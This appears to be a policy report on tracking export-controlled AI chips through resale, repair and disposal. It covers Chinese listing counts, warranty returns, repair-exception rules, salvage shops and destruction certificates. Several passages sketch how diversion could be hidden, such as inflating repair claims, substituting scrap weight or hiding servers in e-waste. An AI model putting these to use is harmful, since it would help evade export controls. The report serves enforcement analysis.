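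A surplus would put more chips on the market at lower prices. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a glut disrupts the orderly resale of older chips to less demanding users. It compares GPUs with Tesla's cars, whose used prices fell by 25 to 30 percent a year after the company cut the price of new ones. Cheap chips would reach many more small buyers, and few owners would spend much on tracking them.

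Fewer chips therefore change hands during a shortage, but diverting each one is more profitable. During a surplus, more chips change hands and each transfer is handled with less care. One country can have a shortage while another has a surplus. 方 reports that after the November 2026 rule, B300 rents rose by almost 10 percent in China, while in the United States they had fallen from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19.

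The same rule brought a sudden wave of resales. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, told CNBC that sellers had offered deals for thousands of B300s, and that one had cited the rule as its reason (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Two other people said the chips had been destined for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. But the rule's license requirements also left owners in Malaysia and the other newly restricted countries with fewer lawful buyers.

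Demand from China may weaken. 方 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to shift their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips.

### Counting listings in China

Grunewald and Fist tried to measure the Chinese market directly. They ran automated searches of Baidu Tieba, a forum that people use as an informal marketplace, and of the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. They checked each result by hand and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips, of which 57 were for servers and 75 were for individual cards.

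Baidu Tieba sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to all 57 server listings and 75 card listings gives 98,400 GPUs, which is presumably how Grunewald and Fist arrived at an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024.

Grunewald and Fist do not trust this total. Some listings are probably fake or offer counterfeit goods, which would inflate it, but it would also leave out sales to large buyers, who probably negotiate directly with suppliers instead of using such sites. They treat the search mainly as evidence that a market exists.

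The stock of 1,200 GPUs is also doubtful. It would mean 150 servers, worth about $42 million at the $281,000 each that EarthMade allegedly paid, and a seller with that much hardware would have little need to advertise on a forum. The presence of middlemen in Shenzhen suggests that several sellers may advertise the same machine. If an average of three sellers listed each machine, the total would fall to about 33,000.

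Nobody appears to have published a comparable count since. The closest is a broker's account in 财经杂志 of a visit to three Hong Kong warehouses on September 3, 2026. He counted at least four B300 servers, eight H100 servers and more than ten H200 servers. That is fewer than 30 machines, though he could see only what the owners chose to show him. The magazine also reported rumors of 1,000 B300 servers in stock in Shenzhen.

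### What a buyer can check

A buyer can learn far more by running a used server than by looking at photographs. nvidia-smi reports each module's serial number, UUID, and lifetime count of certain memory errors. Running the server at full load for a few hours can expose faults in the cooling or memory. Smugglers also test GPUs. Gamers Nexus describes one who drove around the western United States with a GPU testing rig in his Prius.

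These tests show what the buyer is getting, but not who had it before. Buyers also have no public register where they can check whether a module is stolen or diverted.

Manufacturers' warranties often cover only the original purchaser, so a second owner has little reason to contact the manufacturer. Refurbishers offer their own warranties, and Philpot reports that refurbished H100s fetch 15 to 25 percentage points more than untested ones. A dealer that offers a warranty has to record serial numbers to know which claims to honor, so these dealers probably keep better records than the rest of the trade. Second owners may also have trouble updating firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, because some server makers provide updates only to customers with a support contract.

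NVIDIA and the integrators could give honest buyers a reason to report their purchases voluntarily by letting a warranty or support contract pass to a new owner who registers the serial numbers. The manufacturer would have to pay for more repairs, and a smuggler's customer would go without coverage rather than register.

### Why the trail gets shorter

Each resale tends to erase some of a chip's ownership history. A broker who names the supplier risks losing the next deal, because the customer can buy directly from that supplier. A dealer that splits a lot among 30 buyers can't give each of them the original invoice without revealing what it paid. When a startup fails, its records are often lost.

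These losses add up quickly. If each seller had a 70 percent chance of passing on the papers it received, only 24 percent of the machines would still have papers going back to the first owner after four resales. Even a careful later seller cannot repair the gap unless it can find the missing company.

### Buy-backs, resale bans and registered dealers

Any remedy has to account for the benefits of resale. A neocloud or university can buy a used H100 server for roughly a third the price of a new B300 server, and often get it immediately. Each resold server also stays out of the waste stream for a few more years.

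In a buy-back scheme, NVIDIA or an integrator would promise to repurchase old accelerators and check their serial numbers on return. This would keep many chips with companies that already have records of them, but the offer would have to match market prices. Eight A100s would cost about $50,000 at the eBay supercomputer's price, while a server of that type sold for up to $82,000 in China. NVIDIA might also be tempted to scrap the chips it bought back, since they compete with its new ones, and small users would then lose their cheapest supply. A refundable deposit would shift the cost to the buyer, but a 10 percent deposit on a $550,000 server is $55,000, which would do little to deter someone who could sell the server for $3 million.

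A contract that forbids resale costs almost nothing to write. Its main difficulty is the penalty. 财经杂志 saw a supply contract that barred the supplier from selling the buyer's servers to anyone else, on pain of 30 percent of the contract price. One broker explained why such clauses fail. If a supplier agrees to sell a server for 7 million yuan and the market price reaches 13 million before delivery, it can pay the 2.1 million penalty, sell to somebody else and still come out 3.9 million ahead. In general, a seller profits from breaking the contract when:

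S > P × (1 + f)

Here *S* is the price on offer, *P* is the contract price and *f* is the penalty as a share of the contract price. For a B300 server that costs $550,000 and sells for $3 million in China, the penalty would have to be about 4.5 times the purchase price, even if every breach were detected. If only one in five were detected, it would have to be about 22 times. American courts generally refuse to enforce damages clauses that act as punishment, so such a penalty might not be enforceable.

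Manufacturers can't use US patent law to enforce a resale ban, because the Supreme Court held in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) that a company can't use its patents to control a product after selling it, whatever the sales contract says about resale. A strict ban would also make GPUs worse collateral, because lenders rely on being able to sell them. A clause requiring the owner to notify the manufacturer before a sale, and to put the same clause in the next contract, would do less harm, but it would work only as long as every owner complied.

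Governments could instead register dealers, as many American states do with pawnbrokers and scrap-metal yards. A registered dealer would have to identify each seller and buyer, record the serial numbers and check them against a list of missing modules. The better dealers already do some of this, and Stoa promises verified counterparties and a record of every step. The cost would be hardest on small dealers, and the rule would not apply to sales between two data centers unless it included them too. An exemption for small lots would protect hobbyists and laboratories, but a seller could then divide 9,600 A100s into lots just below the limit. Dealers in Hong Kong would have no reason to register with Washington, so American regulators would lose track of a server once it was sold abroad.

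## What happens to the record when a chip is repaired or rebuilt?

An authorized repair usually makes the server's parts list outdated, because the manufacturer tends to replace a failed accelerator with one that has a different serial number. Independent repairers can disrupt the record more. Some move processors from one board to another, while the serial number stays with the old board.

### Where a failed module goes

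In the earlier example, a technician replaced module M-3 in server S-100 with M-21. Before doing so, the technician would restart the machine and check the connections, since the fault may not be in the module. If the fault remained, the operator would send M-3's serial number to the integrator, which would confirm the warranty and authorize a return. Industry sources cited in the Reuters report *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) said that the warranty normally lasts three years and that outside China NVIDIA usually replaces a GPU that becomes defective in that time.

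Some suppliers send the replacement at once from a stock of spares, while others wait for the failed module to arrive. Technicians at the repair depot then test M-3. If it works or they can repair it, it typically joins the spares and may go to another customer months later. Otherwise the depot scraps it or strips it for parts.

| Point in the repair | Modules at the site for that slot | Where M-3 is |
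|---|---|---|
| The replacement arrives before M-3 leaves | Two | At the site |
| M-3 leaves before the replacement arrives | None | In transit or at the depot |
| The depot refurbishes M-3 | One (M-21) | At the depot, then with another customer |
| The depot scraps M-3 | One (M-21) | It no longer exists |

After a module is refurbished, the first integrator may still list it in S-100 while another integrator lists it in a server in Osaka. The depot might also keep M-3's board and replace its processor, so the module would return to service with its old serial number and a different chip.

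Warranty exchanges do help with record-keeping, because a supplier that provides a free replacement module normally wants the old one back. Someone outside the data center therefore checks that the failed module exists and reads its number. Few other people ever ask the owner to produce the chip. Once the warranty ends, an operator can report that a module failed and was scrapped, and no supplier will expect it back.

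### Returns from a site with 10,000 GPUs

At the rate Meta recorded while training on H100s, a site with 10,000 GPUs would have about 610 GPU failures a year, or about 910 counting memory failures. That is 50 to 75 a month. The number of returns is probably somewhat lower, because a fault can interrupt training even when the module isn't broken.

Other published rates are harder to use because it is unclear whether they are percentages of servers or of GPUs, which makes an eightfold difference. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites a failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that engineers cut the daily failure rate in a cluster of thousands of GPUs from 2 percent to 0.1 percent.

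| Published rate | Failures a year at 10,000 GPUs, if it counts servers | If it counts GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2–5 percent a month | 300–750 | 2,400–6,000 |
| BlueLM cluster, 0.1 percent a day | About 460 | 3,650 |

The server reading fits Meta's figures much better, although both rates probably include failures in other parts of the machine. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate that 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. That is roughly 1,750 failures a year for 10,000 GPUs, about double Meta's rate.

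Failures also come in bursts. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), which proposes a way to keep training when GPUs fail, cites a cluster of 16,000 A100s whose failure rate varied sevenfold. The same site might therefore return 25 modules in one month and 175 in another, so an official could not treat the higher count as a sign of diversion.

Returns also complicate inspections. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* simulates recovery from a hardware failure in three or five days, but notes that this may be too short for hardware in high demand. If each of 910 failed modules left a gap for five days, about 12 would be missing on a typical day, but six-week gaps would raise that to about 105, or 1 percent of the site's modules. A dishonest operator could use repairs to explain a loss of that size. An inspector could ask for the return authorizations and check them with the supplier, which would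 have no reason to invent them.

Counting GPUs electronically does not avoid this problem, because some faults make a GPU disappear from the server's software while it is still in the machine. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, attributed 2 percent of the faults in its clusters to such "card dropouts", according to *From Detection to Recovery*. An inspector who finds only seven GPUs listed in an eight-GPU server should open the case before concluding that one is missing.

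The part that fails can determine whether the chip keeps its identity. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) examined two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer with A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. Memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware, and a small control processor inside the GPU was the least reliable component. Memory looks less reliable in Meta's data, where it accounts for about a third of the 220 failures. But Meta counted interruptions to training, while Cui counted errors, many of which may not have required a repair.

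When a data-center GPU has its memory and processor in one package, a repair depot can't easily replace either alone. A permanent fault in either will often require a new package or module, which gives at least part of the product a new identity.

### Replacement parts under US export law

Under the November 2026 rule, sending a single replacement accelerator to Malaysia requires a license, just as sending a full server does. But License Exception RPL in the EAR allows some replacement parts and repaired goods to be sent without one. Advanced chips were eligible in July 2026, when eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* listed RPL among the few exceptions available for 3A090 and 4A090 items, even for countries under a US arms embargo.

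The November rule probably did not change this. A correction in the Federal Register shows that the October 2023 chip rule already referred to the repair exception, so repealing the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 would not by itself remove it. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also amended the part of the EAR that contains the exceptions, so a repairer should check the current text.

eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* sets the conditions. Each new part must replace one old part and must not improve the equipment, so a supplier that has run out of H100s can't send a faster H200 instead. The customer must destroy the old part or promptly return it, but the text doesn't specify a number of days. Nobody may use the exception to stockpile spares abroad, although a supplier may replenish spares that the government authorized along with the original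 equipment.

A circuit board with components mounted on it counts as a part, so a single accelerator module appears to qualify. A baseboard with eight modules is more doubtful, because the exception excludes "major subsystems" made of several such assemblies. Another paragraph allows replacement of whole defective machines, but only if they went abroad under a license or other authorization that BIS granted. On a strict reading, this might exclude a server that reached Malaysia before November 2026, because the buyer needed no license then. The paragraph on whole machines also excludes equipment that has only worn out, while the paragraph on parts covers worn components.

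The equipment under repair must have reached its current owner lawfully, and the exporter must not have broken the conditions of the original approval. If a company other than the original exporter sends the part, it has to confirm that the original transaction was properly authorized. An owner who bought a server third-hand, without papers, may have trouble getting a replacement module even if every earlier sale was legal. This gives owners outside the United States a reason to ask for records of a server's history when they buy it, and to keep them.

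The repair exception covers local repairs less clearly. It refers to exports and reexports but doesn't mention in-country transfers, while the new license requirement also applies to shipments within Malaysia. If a depot in Penang supplies a module from its own stock to a data center in Johor, the module gets a new end user without crossing a border, so the delivery may need a license. An American company's data center could use the separate exclusion, as long as the supplier reported the delivery. Sending a failed module from Malaysia to Taiwan for repair normally needs no license under the country rules, but the return shipment would need one unless the repair exception applied.

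BIS already requires detailed repair records for some other goods. Companies that use the exception for certain explosives detectors or military items must record what they repaired, where it was, and who received the replacement, and must keep certification that the old part was returned or destroyed. The rule does not name AI chips, whose repairers have only the general duty to keep export records. The special records do not have to include serial numbers, but the same regulation requires a list of serial numbers for customs when certain guns enter the United States for repair.

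Adding accelerators to the special record-keeping list would be a modest change, and BIS could require the serial numbers of both the failed and the replacement module. For the 10,000-GPU site, that would mean 600 to 900 entries a year. Without the old numbers, a supplier could claim 900 replacements when only 600 modules had failed and send 300 extra chips, and the total would still look normal. NVIDIA and its customers would probably object that the records reveal how often NVIDIA's products fail. BIS could keep the records confidential, and it only needs to check that each new module matches an old one.

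BIS can also use repairs to pressure buyers that refuse inspections. No license exception is available when a party to the transaction is on the Unverified List, so a listed buyer would have to apply for a license even to replace one broken module. This would be a noticeable burden for a large data center, which has dozens of failures a month.

### What a warranty claim can reveal

A warranty claim can expose diversion because it contains a serial number and a return address. If the sales file lists a customer in Malaysia for a module but the claim comes from Shenzhen, the manufacturer has a reason to investigate. Gigabyte could already trace a server found in Shanghai back to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

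There appears to be no public case of a warranty claim exposing a diverted chip. Claims often come through the reseller that sold the machine, so the manufacturer may see only the reseller's address. A claim may also differ from the manufacturer's records because an honest owner moved the server or bought it used. The manufacturer would do best to treat a mismatch as a reason to ask for the chip's history, since refusing every mismatched claim would punish lawful buyers and drive them to repair shops that don't ask for any records.

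This process relies too heavily on labels. *Nvidia reportedly denies RTX 5090 warranty over faded serial number* (Liu, 2026) describes a customer who said NVIDIA rejected a warranty claim because the serial number on a gaming card's bracket was unreadable. Other customers reported the same problem. If NVIDIA treated data-center modules this way, it would turn away some honest owners along with anyone who had removed a label to hide a module's origin. Reading the number electronically would avoid the problem for modules that still run.

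People who hold diverted chips have little reason to risk sending them to the manufacturer for repair. NVIDIA can't lawfully repair or replace restricted products in China, according to BNN Bloomberg. The text of the repair exception suggests a narrower ban, since the exception could apparently cover an A100 that NVIDIA sold there lawfully before September 2022. It would not cover a smuggled H100, because the original export was illegal. General Prohibition Ten would also bar anyone who knew of the smuggling from repairing the chip. These rules deny support to smugglers' customers, but they also mean the manufacturer rarely learns the serial numbers of those customers' chips.

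### Repair shops in China

By July 2025, about a dozen small companies in China were repairing advanced NVIDIA chips, two of them told Reuters. They repaired A100s but worked mainly on H100s, which the United States had banned from sale in China before their launch. Buying, selling and repairing these chips is legal in China, but the people Reuters interviewed asked not to be named.

One Shenzhen firm had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years and began repairing AI chips in late 2024. Its owners soon set up a separate company for the AI chip work, with a test room that could hold 256 servers. The other firm switched in 2025 from renting out GPUs to repairing them.

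| Firm | Repairs a month | Price per repair |
|---|---|---|
| Former gaming-GPU repairer | Up to 500 | 10,000–20,000 yuan ($1,400–2,800) |
| Former GPU rental firm | Up to 200 | About 10 percent of the GPU's original price |

The repair firms' services included testing software, fixing fans, diagnosing faults in boards and memory, and replacing broken parts. At full capacity, the larger firm would take in $700,000 to $1.4 million a month.

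Losing the warranty is unlikely to deter many buyers, even though some faults are beyond repair and an independent shop's work may not last. An NVIDIA spokesperson said that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but repairs cost little compared with the rent a GPU can earn. If 9 percent of GPUs fail in a year and each repair costs $2,800, repairs would average about $250 a year per GPU. Reuters' sources were more pessimistic, saying that a GPU typically runs for two to five years before it needs repair. Even if half of all GPUs needed a $2,800 repair every year, the average would be $1,400 a year per GPU, while an H100 could earn roughly $20,000 a year in rent at the September 2026 American rate.

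The volume of repairs supports the view that many chips reached China illegally, but it is a poor way to count them. Together the two firms could repair 8,400 chips a year. That would correspond to about 93,000 working GPUs if 9 percent fail each year, but only 17,000 to 42,000 if chips last two to five years between repairs. Both estimates assume the two firms work at full capacity and leave out the other ten or so shops. Some of the A100s will also have been bought lawfully before the ban.

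Estimates of smuggling have since grown. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* attributes the figure in its title to leading analysts. At Meta's lower failure rate of 6 percent, 90,000 of 1.5 million GPUs would fail each year, while a dozen shops as busy as the largest one in 2025 could repair 72,000. The estimate could still be right, because the repair trade may have expanded and owners may discard some broken chips.

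NVIDIA has also changed its public position. On December 1, 2026, Jensen Huang acknowledged under oath that some of its chips had been diverted to China, according to the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He had previously insisted that there was "no evidence" of smuggling (Serrano, 2026, *Jensen Huang’s Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him*). The committee questioned him behind closed doors and he apparently gave few details, so his admission confirms the diversion but doesn't help establish its scale.

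Repair shops that guarantee their work, like dealers that offer warranties, probably record serial numbers. Those records may be useful, but a Chinese repairer has no duty to share them with NVIDIA and would lose its customers if it did.

### Processors on new boards

A dead board can still have a working processor. Gamers Nexus found repair shops in China that salvage valuable silicon from the broken boards of restricted GPUs. Some modify cards by hand to give them more memory than any version NVIDIA officially sells. The investigation describes these businesses as ordinary repair shops that sometimes handle export-controlled products. One person it interviewed did not consider removing and remounting a GPU very difficult.

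Salvage is often a sensible repair because it keeps an expensive processor in use and reduces waste. If the owner and location stay the same, it need not involve diversion. But Gamers Nexus also spoke to a Chinese national in the United States who bought graphics cards, stripped them and shipped the GPUs to companies in China, which violates US export law. Even if declared honestly, a shipment of bare processors would have a quite different customs value and quantity from a shipment of finished cards.

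Extra memory lets a card run larger AI models, but it doesn't make the processor faster. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has 24 gigabytes. A model with 40 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, needs 40 gigabytes for the parameters alone, so it would not fit on the original card but would fit on one rebuilt with 48 gigabytes. The card's TPP would stay at about 5,300, a third of the H100's, because the formula doesn't include memory. Several rebuilt gaming cards would be a poor substitute for a data-center server in training a large model, because they lack its fast connections between GPUs.

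A rebuilt card has no reliable history because its parts have different histories. The processor may come from a gaming card sold in California, the memory from a dead server, and the board from a factory that has never dealt with NVIDIA. The new board may have no NVIDIA serial number, or one that belonged to another product. The gaming card's old board keeps its serial number after the processor is removed, and somebody could sell it to a buyer who doesn't look under the heat sink. If the rebuilder copied that number onto the new board, an empty board and a working card might share it.

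Nobody has published a count of rebuilt cards. If a dozen shops each rebuilt 500 a month and did no other work, they would produce 72,000 a year. That is less than 1 percent of the 8 million chips a year implied by Philpot's figures for the largest cloud companies, and the real share is probably far smaller because most of the shops' work is ordinary repair. The total would be more significant next to smuggling, since 72,000 is about half the median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024.

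### What registers of servers, boards and chips would show

Whether a repair would show up in a register depends on what the register lists. The table applies if somebody reads the identifiers after each event and reports them honestly.

| Event | Register of servers | Register of boards | Register of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician replaces a failed module | No change | Old and new modules | Old and new chips |
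| An owner strips the accelerators from a server | No change | Missing modules | Missing chips |
| A repairer moves a processor to another board | No change | Old board looks intact; new one may have no entry | The same chip on another board |
| A repairer adds memory | No change | No change | No change |
| A rebuilder uses a processor from a gaming card | No change | New board may have no entry | No entry, unless the register covers gaming cards |

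A server register would miss all five events. A register of modules and cards would catch the most common one, the authorized replacement, and the operator could supply the numbers with software it already has. Adding chip identifiers would help with rebuilt boards only if each identifier stayed with its processor and outsiders could trust the reading. It is unclear whether NVIDIA's UUID meets either condition on a rebuilt card.

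A register of boards would therefore be enough for most purposes, with chip identifiers as a further check on boards that have no entry. Its main weakness would be modules that operators or depots had marked as dead, because a rebuilder needs only the processor from such a module and could reuse it on a board the register had never listed.

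## What proves that a retired accelerator was destroyed?

Usually nothing does. An owner that pays an ITAD firm to destroy old equipment normally gets a certificate of destruction, but it may list only hard drives or the weight of the load. The standards that ITAD firms follow protect data and the environment, so a firm can meet all of them and still sell the accelerators in working order. That is fine if the owner knows about the sale, but an accelerator falsely certified as destroyed drops out of every record while it is still in use.

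### A rack leaves service

Most of the largest cloud companies replace their main servers every three to five years, according to Linda Li of Li-Tong Group, the parent company of the IT asset disposition firm Re-Teck. She told Resource Recycling (2026) that the first real wave of GPU-dense servers would probably retire between 2026 and 2029.

Suppose a cloud company in Virginia retires a rack of four servers with 32 A100s in total. An asset manager approves the decision, and any lessor or lender with a claim on the machines has to agree. Technicians shut the servers down, take them out of the rack and scan their asset tags. They often remove the drives, which hold customers' data, and wipe or shred them on site. A driver then takes the servers to the ITAD firm's plant.

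At the plant, workers count the servers again, wipe any remaining storage, and test and grade the equipment. The firm sells what works, whole or as parts. It shreds what nobody will buy and sends the fragments to a smelter. Li calls shredding "a last resort", because GPU servers contain so many valuable components.

The table shows a typical set of papers. Practice varies between companies.

| Step | Who signs | What the paper usually identifies |
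|---|---|---|
| Decision to retire | Asset manager; any lessor or lender | Servers, by asset tag |
| De-installation | Data-center technician | Servers, and drives removed separately |
| Transport | Site staff and driver | Pallets or servers, by quantity |
| Data wiping | Technician, and whoever checks the result | Drives, by serial number |
| Testing and grading | ITAD technician | Servers, sometimes accelerators |
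| Resale | ITAD firm and buyer | Products on the invoice |
| Parts recovery | Often only the ITAD firm's own staff | Parts, by type and quantity |
| Shredding | ITAD firm, sometimes a witness | Serial numbers or weight |
| Smelting | Smelter | Weight and metal content |

### What the standards protect

The main US government guidance on wiping data is NIST's Special Publication 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which describes three methods. "Clear" protects against simple attempts to recover data, and "purge" protects against laboratory techniques while leaving the device potentially reusable. "Destroy" gives the same protection as purging and also makes the device unusable for storage. The July 2025 draft notes that the concern is the recorded data rather than the media itself. The final version, published that September, refers readers to other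 standards for most technical details, according to NIST's announcement, also titled *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*.

This guidance requires very little for an accelerator because the draft advises organizations to concentrate on storage that keeps data without power, and an accelerator's main memory loses its data when the power goes off. An ITAD firm could shred every drive in the Virginia rack, correctly certify that it had destroyed the storage, and still sell all 32 A100s.

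NAID AAA, a certification for data-destruction companies, has a similar gap. The trade association i-SIGMA runs the program, and its *Certification Specifications Reference Manual* (2026) sets strict rules for drives. A certified company must log each drive's serial number unless the client signs an opt-out. To test wiping, an auditor gives the company two drives with known data and picks two more that the company has already processed. A laboratory then tries to recover data from all four, and the company fails if the laboratory succeeds with any of them.

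The manual has a separate category for destroying products, which could cover accelerators. The company must describe its method to the client in advance and keep the agreement for three years. But it doesn't have to record serial numbers or reduce the product to a particular size. Companies may also sell refurbished equipment after erasing its memory, if they tell the client.

Recyclers have two further standards, R2 and e-Stewards. R2, which belongs to the nonprofit SERI, covers reuse, recycling and data security. SERI's *An Auditor Guide to Incoming & Outgoing Transaction Sheets* tells auditors to pick a sample of shipments and compare the invoices, packing lists and processing records. Quantities may be recorded by piece or by weight, and auditors sample serial numbers only where a shipment has them. The minimum reports in SERI's *Summary reports for tracking throughput* list the type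 and quantity of equipment but no serial numbers.

R2 auditors make two checks that could expose diversion. They look for buyers whose names have nothing to do with electronics, such as tire companies, and would presumably notice a buyer called Janford Realtor. They also check that international shipments are legal in the exporting, transit and importing countries. In principle that includes US export controls, although an auditor who mostly deals with waste law may not recognize a 3A090 chip. An R2 company can stop tracking material once it reaches another R2-certified company, according to SERI (2021).

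e-Stewards belongs to the Basel Action Network, a campaign group against exports of toxic waste. It is stricter about individual items. Under the Basel Action Network's *The e-Stewards Standard for Ethical and Responsible Reuse, Recycling, and Disposition* (2022), a recycler must record the manufacturer's identification number for most devices and components it sells for reuse. But it need not disclose the buyer if the goods work and sell for at least three times their scrap value. This is a sensible way to tell reuse from dumping. It also means that a recycler can keep the buyer of almost any working accelerator confidential, because even an old A100 is worth far more than its metal.

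The same standard requires recyclers to compare what comes in with what goes out at least every six months, by weight or by number of items. They must take corrective action if more than 5 percent is unaccounted for. A plant that received 2,000 tonnes could therefore be missing 100 tonnes without having to act. That is the weight of about 770 eight-GPU servers, at roughly 130 kilograms each.

| Standard | Main purpose | Serial number of each accelerator | Sale of a working accelerator |
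|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-88 | Protect data | Only if the owner treats it as storage | Outside its scope |
| NAID AAA | Protect data | Not required | Allowed after erasure, if the client knows |
| R2 | Safe recycling and data security | Not in the minimum reports | Allowed |
| e-Stewards | Prevent harmful dumping | Generally required for reuse | Allowed, and the buyer can stay confidential |

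### What a certificate contains

Certificates of destruction differ widely. The most detailed follow the NIST draft's recommendation to record the manufacturer, model, serial number, method and destination, and the name and signature of the person who checked the result. The vendor Data Destruction promises an asset list, the method, the date and a witness's signature on its page *Data Center Decommissioning & Cloud Migration*. Some similar-sounding services cover only storage. In Dell's *Data Sanitization and Data Destruction Services*, "data destruction" means shredding the parts that hold data.

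Other certificates describe much of the load by weight. Greentec's *Certificate of Recycling* (2026), issued to the University of Waterloo in Canada, lists 101 pounds of plastic and metal breakage. It certifies that Greentec processed the load to recover reusable devices and parts as well as scrap, and that it removed and destroyed the ID tags. Removing the tags protects the university but makes the equipment harder to recognize later, though an accelerator would still report its electronic serial number if someone switched it on.

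Weight is poor evidence that a particular accelerator was destroyed. If each A100 module weighs two kilograms, the 32 from Virginia weigh 64 kilograms. A dishonest worker could substitute 64 kilograms of old circuit boards that cost perhaps a few hundred dollars and keep the accelerators, which would be worth about $198,000 at the eBay supercomputer's price of $6,200 each.

Serial numbers are better evidence, but a worker can copy them from a list without destroying anything. Photographs help if they show the number and the damaged processor together, though someone could reuse an old picture or photograph a different board with the right label. A witness can prevent this only by watching the processor itself being destroyed, because seeing a closed crate go into a shredder doesn't show what was inside.

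The owner has little reason to insist on more proof than the certificate. If a recycler later exports a chip illegally, the certificate helps the owner show that it did not know. i-SIGMA requires NAID AAA companies to carry at least $2 million of general liability insurance. That is about the price of four new B300 servers, and the policy may not cover stolen hardware.

A false certificate could also let a customer abroad evade the one-for-one rule in the EAR's repair exception. If the customer claimed to have destroyed a working accelerator but kept it and received a replacement, it would have two chips where BIS authorized one.

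### When the promises were false

Nobody appears to have publicly documented an AI accelerator that reached the market after an ITAD firm certified its destruction. The evidence comes from other electronics, where owners have discovered several times that their equipment did not go where they thought.

In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that Morgan Stanley's brokerage arm would pay $35 million over its handling of customer data. The company had hired a moving firm with no experience in data destruction to decommission thousands of drives and servers. The movers sold many of them to another company, and some appeared on an internet auction site with customer data still on them. Morgan Stanley never recovered most of the devices. It could have noticed the problem earlier by matching each device with a record of its disposal.

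Total Reclaim, a large recycler in Seattle, helped found the e-Stewards program. It told customers that it recycled their equipment safely while secretly exporting millions of pounds of flat-screen monitors to Hong Kong. The Basel Action Network discovered this by hiding GPS trackers in old monitors. In 2019 a federal court sentenced each of the two owners to 28 months in prison.

The network wrote in Resource Recycling (2016) that audits can miss such exports. An auditor can see how a plant handles material in the building, but the improper shipment may leave at night or from another site. e-Stewards now uses trackers to check its own members, and Recycling Today reports that the program has combined them with random, unannounced inspections since 2017.

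Tracking studies have found very different export rates. In 2016 the Basel Action Network reported that about a third of 205 devices tracked in the United States had gone abroad. A later study in ten European countries found that 19 of 314 devices, or 6 percent, had been exported. Both studies tracked cheap or broken office equipment, which recyclers export to avoid the cost of handling it properly. Neither rate applies to accelerators, which people divert because they are valuable.

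The Basel Action Network's latest investigation, announced in *Following the Smoke* (2025), used trade data, field observations and GPS tracking to study ten US companies. The network says these companies sent more than 10,000 containers of old electronics abroad over 26 months from the start of 2023. Resource Recycling puts the total weight at about 169,000 tonnes and the value at over $1 billion. Most of the shipments went to Malaysia through ports in California and Texas. The network also estimates that e-waste may have made up about 6 percent of all US exports to Malaysia from 2023 to 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

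By these figures, an average container held 17 tonnes of equipment worth about $100,000. One new B300 server is worth more than the contents of five such containers. A smuggler could therefore hide a few servers in shipments that customs officers have little reason to inspect piece by piece, although no reported case shows this happening.

The network has a stake in these findings because it runs a standard that competes with R2. Recyclers have also challenged its interpretation of tracker data, as in a dispute Recycling Today describes over monitors sent to Guatemala. A tracker can show that a monitor reached Guatemala, but not whether anyone there repaired it.

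### Scrap that crosses a border

The Basel Convention is a treaty on cross-border shipments of hazardous and certain other wastes. Since January 1, 2025, it has required prior informed consent for all electronic waste, hazardous or not, according to a guide from its secretariat. The exporting country must notify the importing country and any transit countries, and wait for their consent. The new rules also cover components and the fragments left after shredding, according to the convention's summary of the changes. Some clean materials are listed separately and follow other rules, according to EPA's *New International Requirements for Electrical and Electronic Waste*.

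The United States is not a party to the treaty, so countries that are parties generally may not trade controlled waste with it without a separate agreement. The United States has such agreements with Canada and through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which updated its electronic waste rules in OECD (2024). Resource Recycling reports that an American recycler can therefore send circuit boards to smelters in Japan or Belgium with those countries' consent, but that Southeast Asian countries can't lawfully accept the same boards. A recycler that ships them to Malaysia anyway may break Malaysian law without breaking any American waste law.

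Export controls apply separately. Calling an accelerator "scrap" on an invoice does not change its classification, because code 3A090 depends on the chip's performance. The EAR do not appear to contain a general exemption for used or discarded goods, so a working A100 needs the same license whether the seller calls it scrap or refurbished. Shredded fragments can't process anything, so they are no longer a 3A090 chip in any practical sense.

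A dead module with an intact processor is harder to classify because repair shops can move the processor to another board. An EAR interpretation for scrapped munitions offers a useful test, which is whether crushing, cutting or mangling has made the item useless beyond any possibility of restoration. BIS does not appear to have published a similar test for accelerators. Until it does, a careful exporter should treat the dead module as a controlled chip.

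Suppose the Malaysian hosting firm wants to send 100 dead modules to a scrapper in Thailand. If the processors are intact, the firm should assume it needs a US license, and it also needs Thailand's consent under the Basel Convention. Crushing the processors first would probably remove the need for a US license, but the waste rules would still apply to the pieces. Environmental officials check whether the goods are waste, so a smuggler can satisfy them by showing that the modules work, but BIS would see working modules as a reason to stop the shipment.

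### What cloud companies disclose

Large cloud companies publish figures on how much equipment they reuse, but these are of little use for tracking accelerators. Microsoft reported that it reused or recycled about 91 percent of its servers and components in 2024. Google says it has resold tens of millions of components since 2015. Neither figure separates accelerators from drives, memory and other parts. Microsoft's figure also combines reuse, which gives a GPU a new holder, with recycling, after which the GPU should no longer exist.

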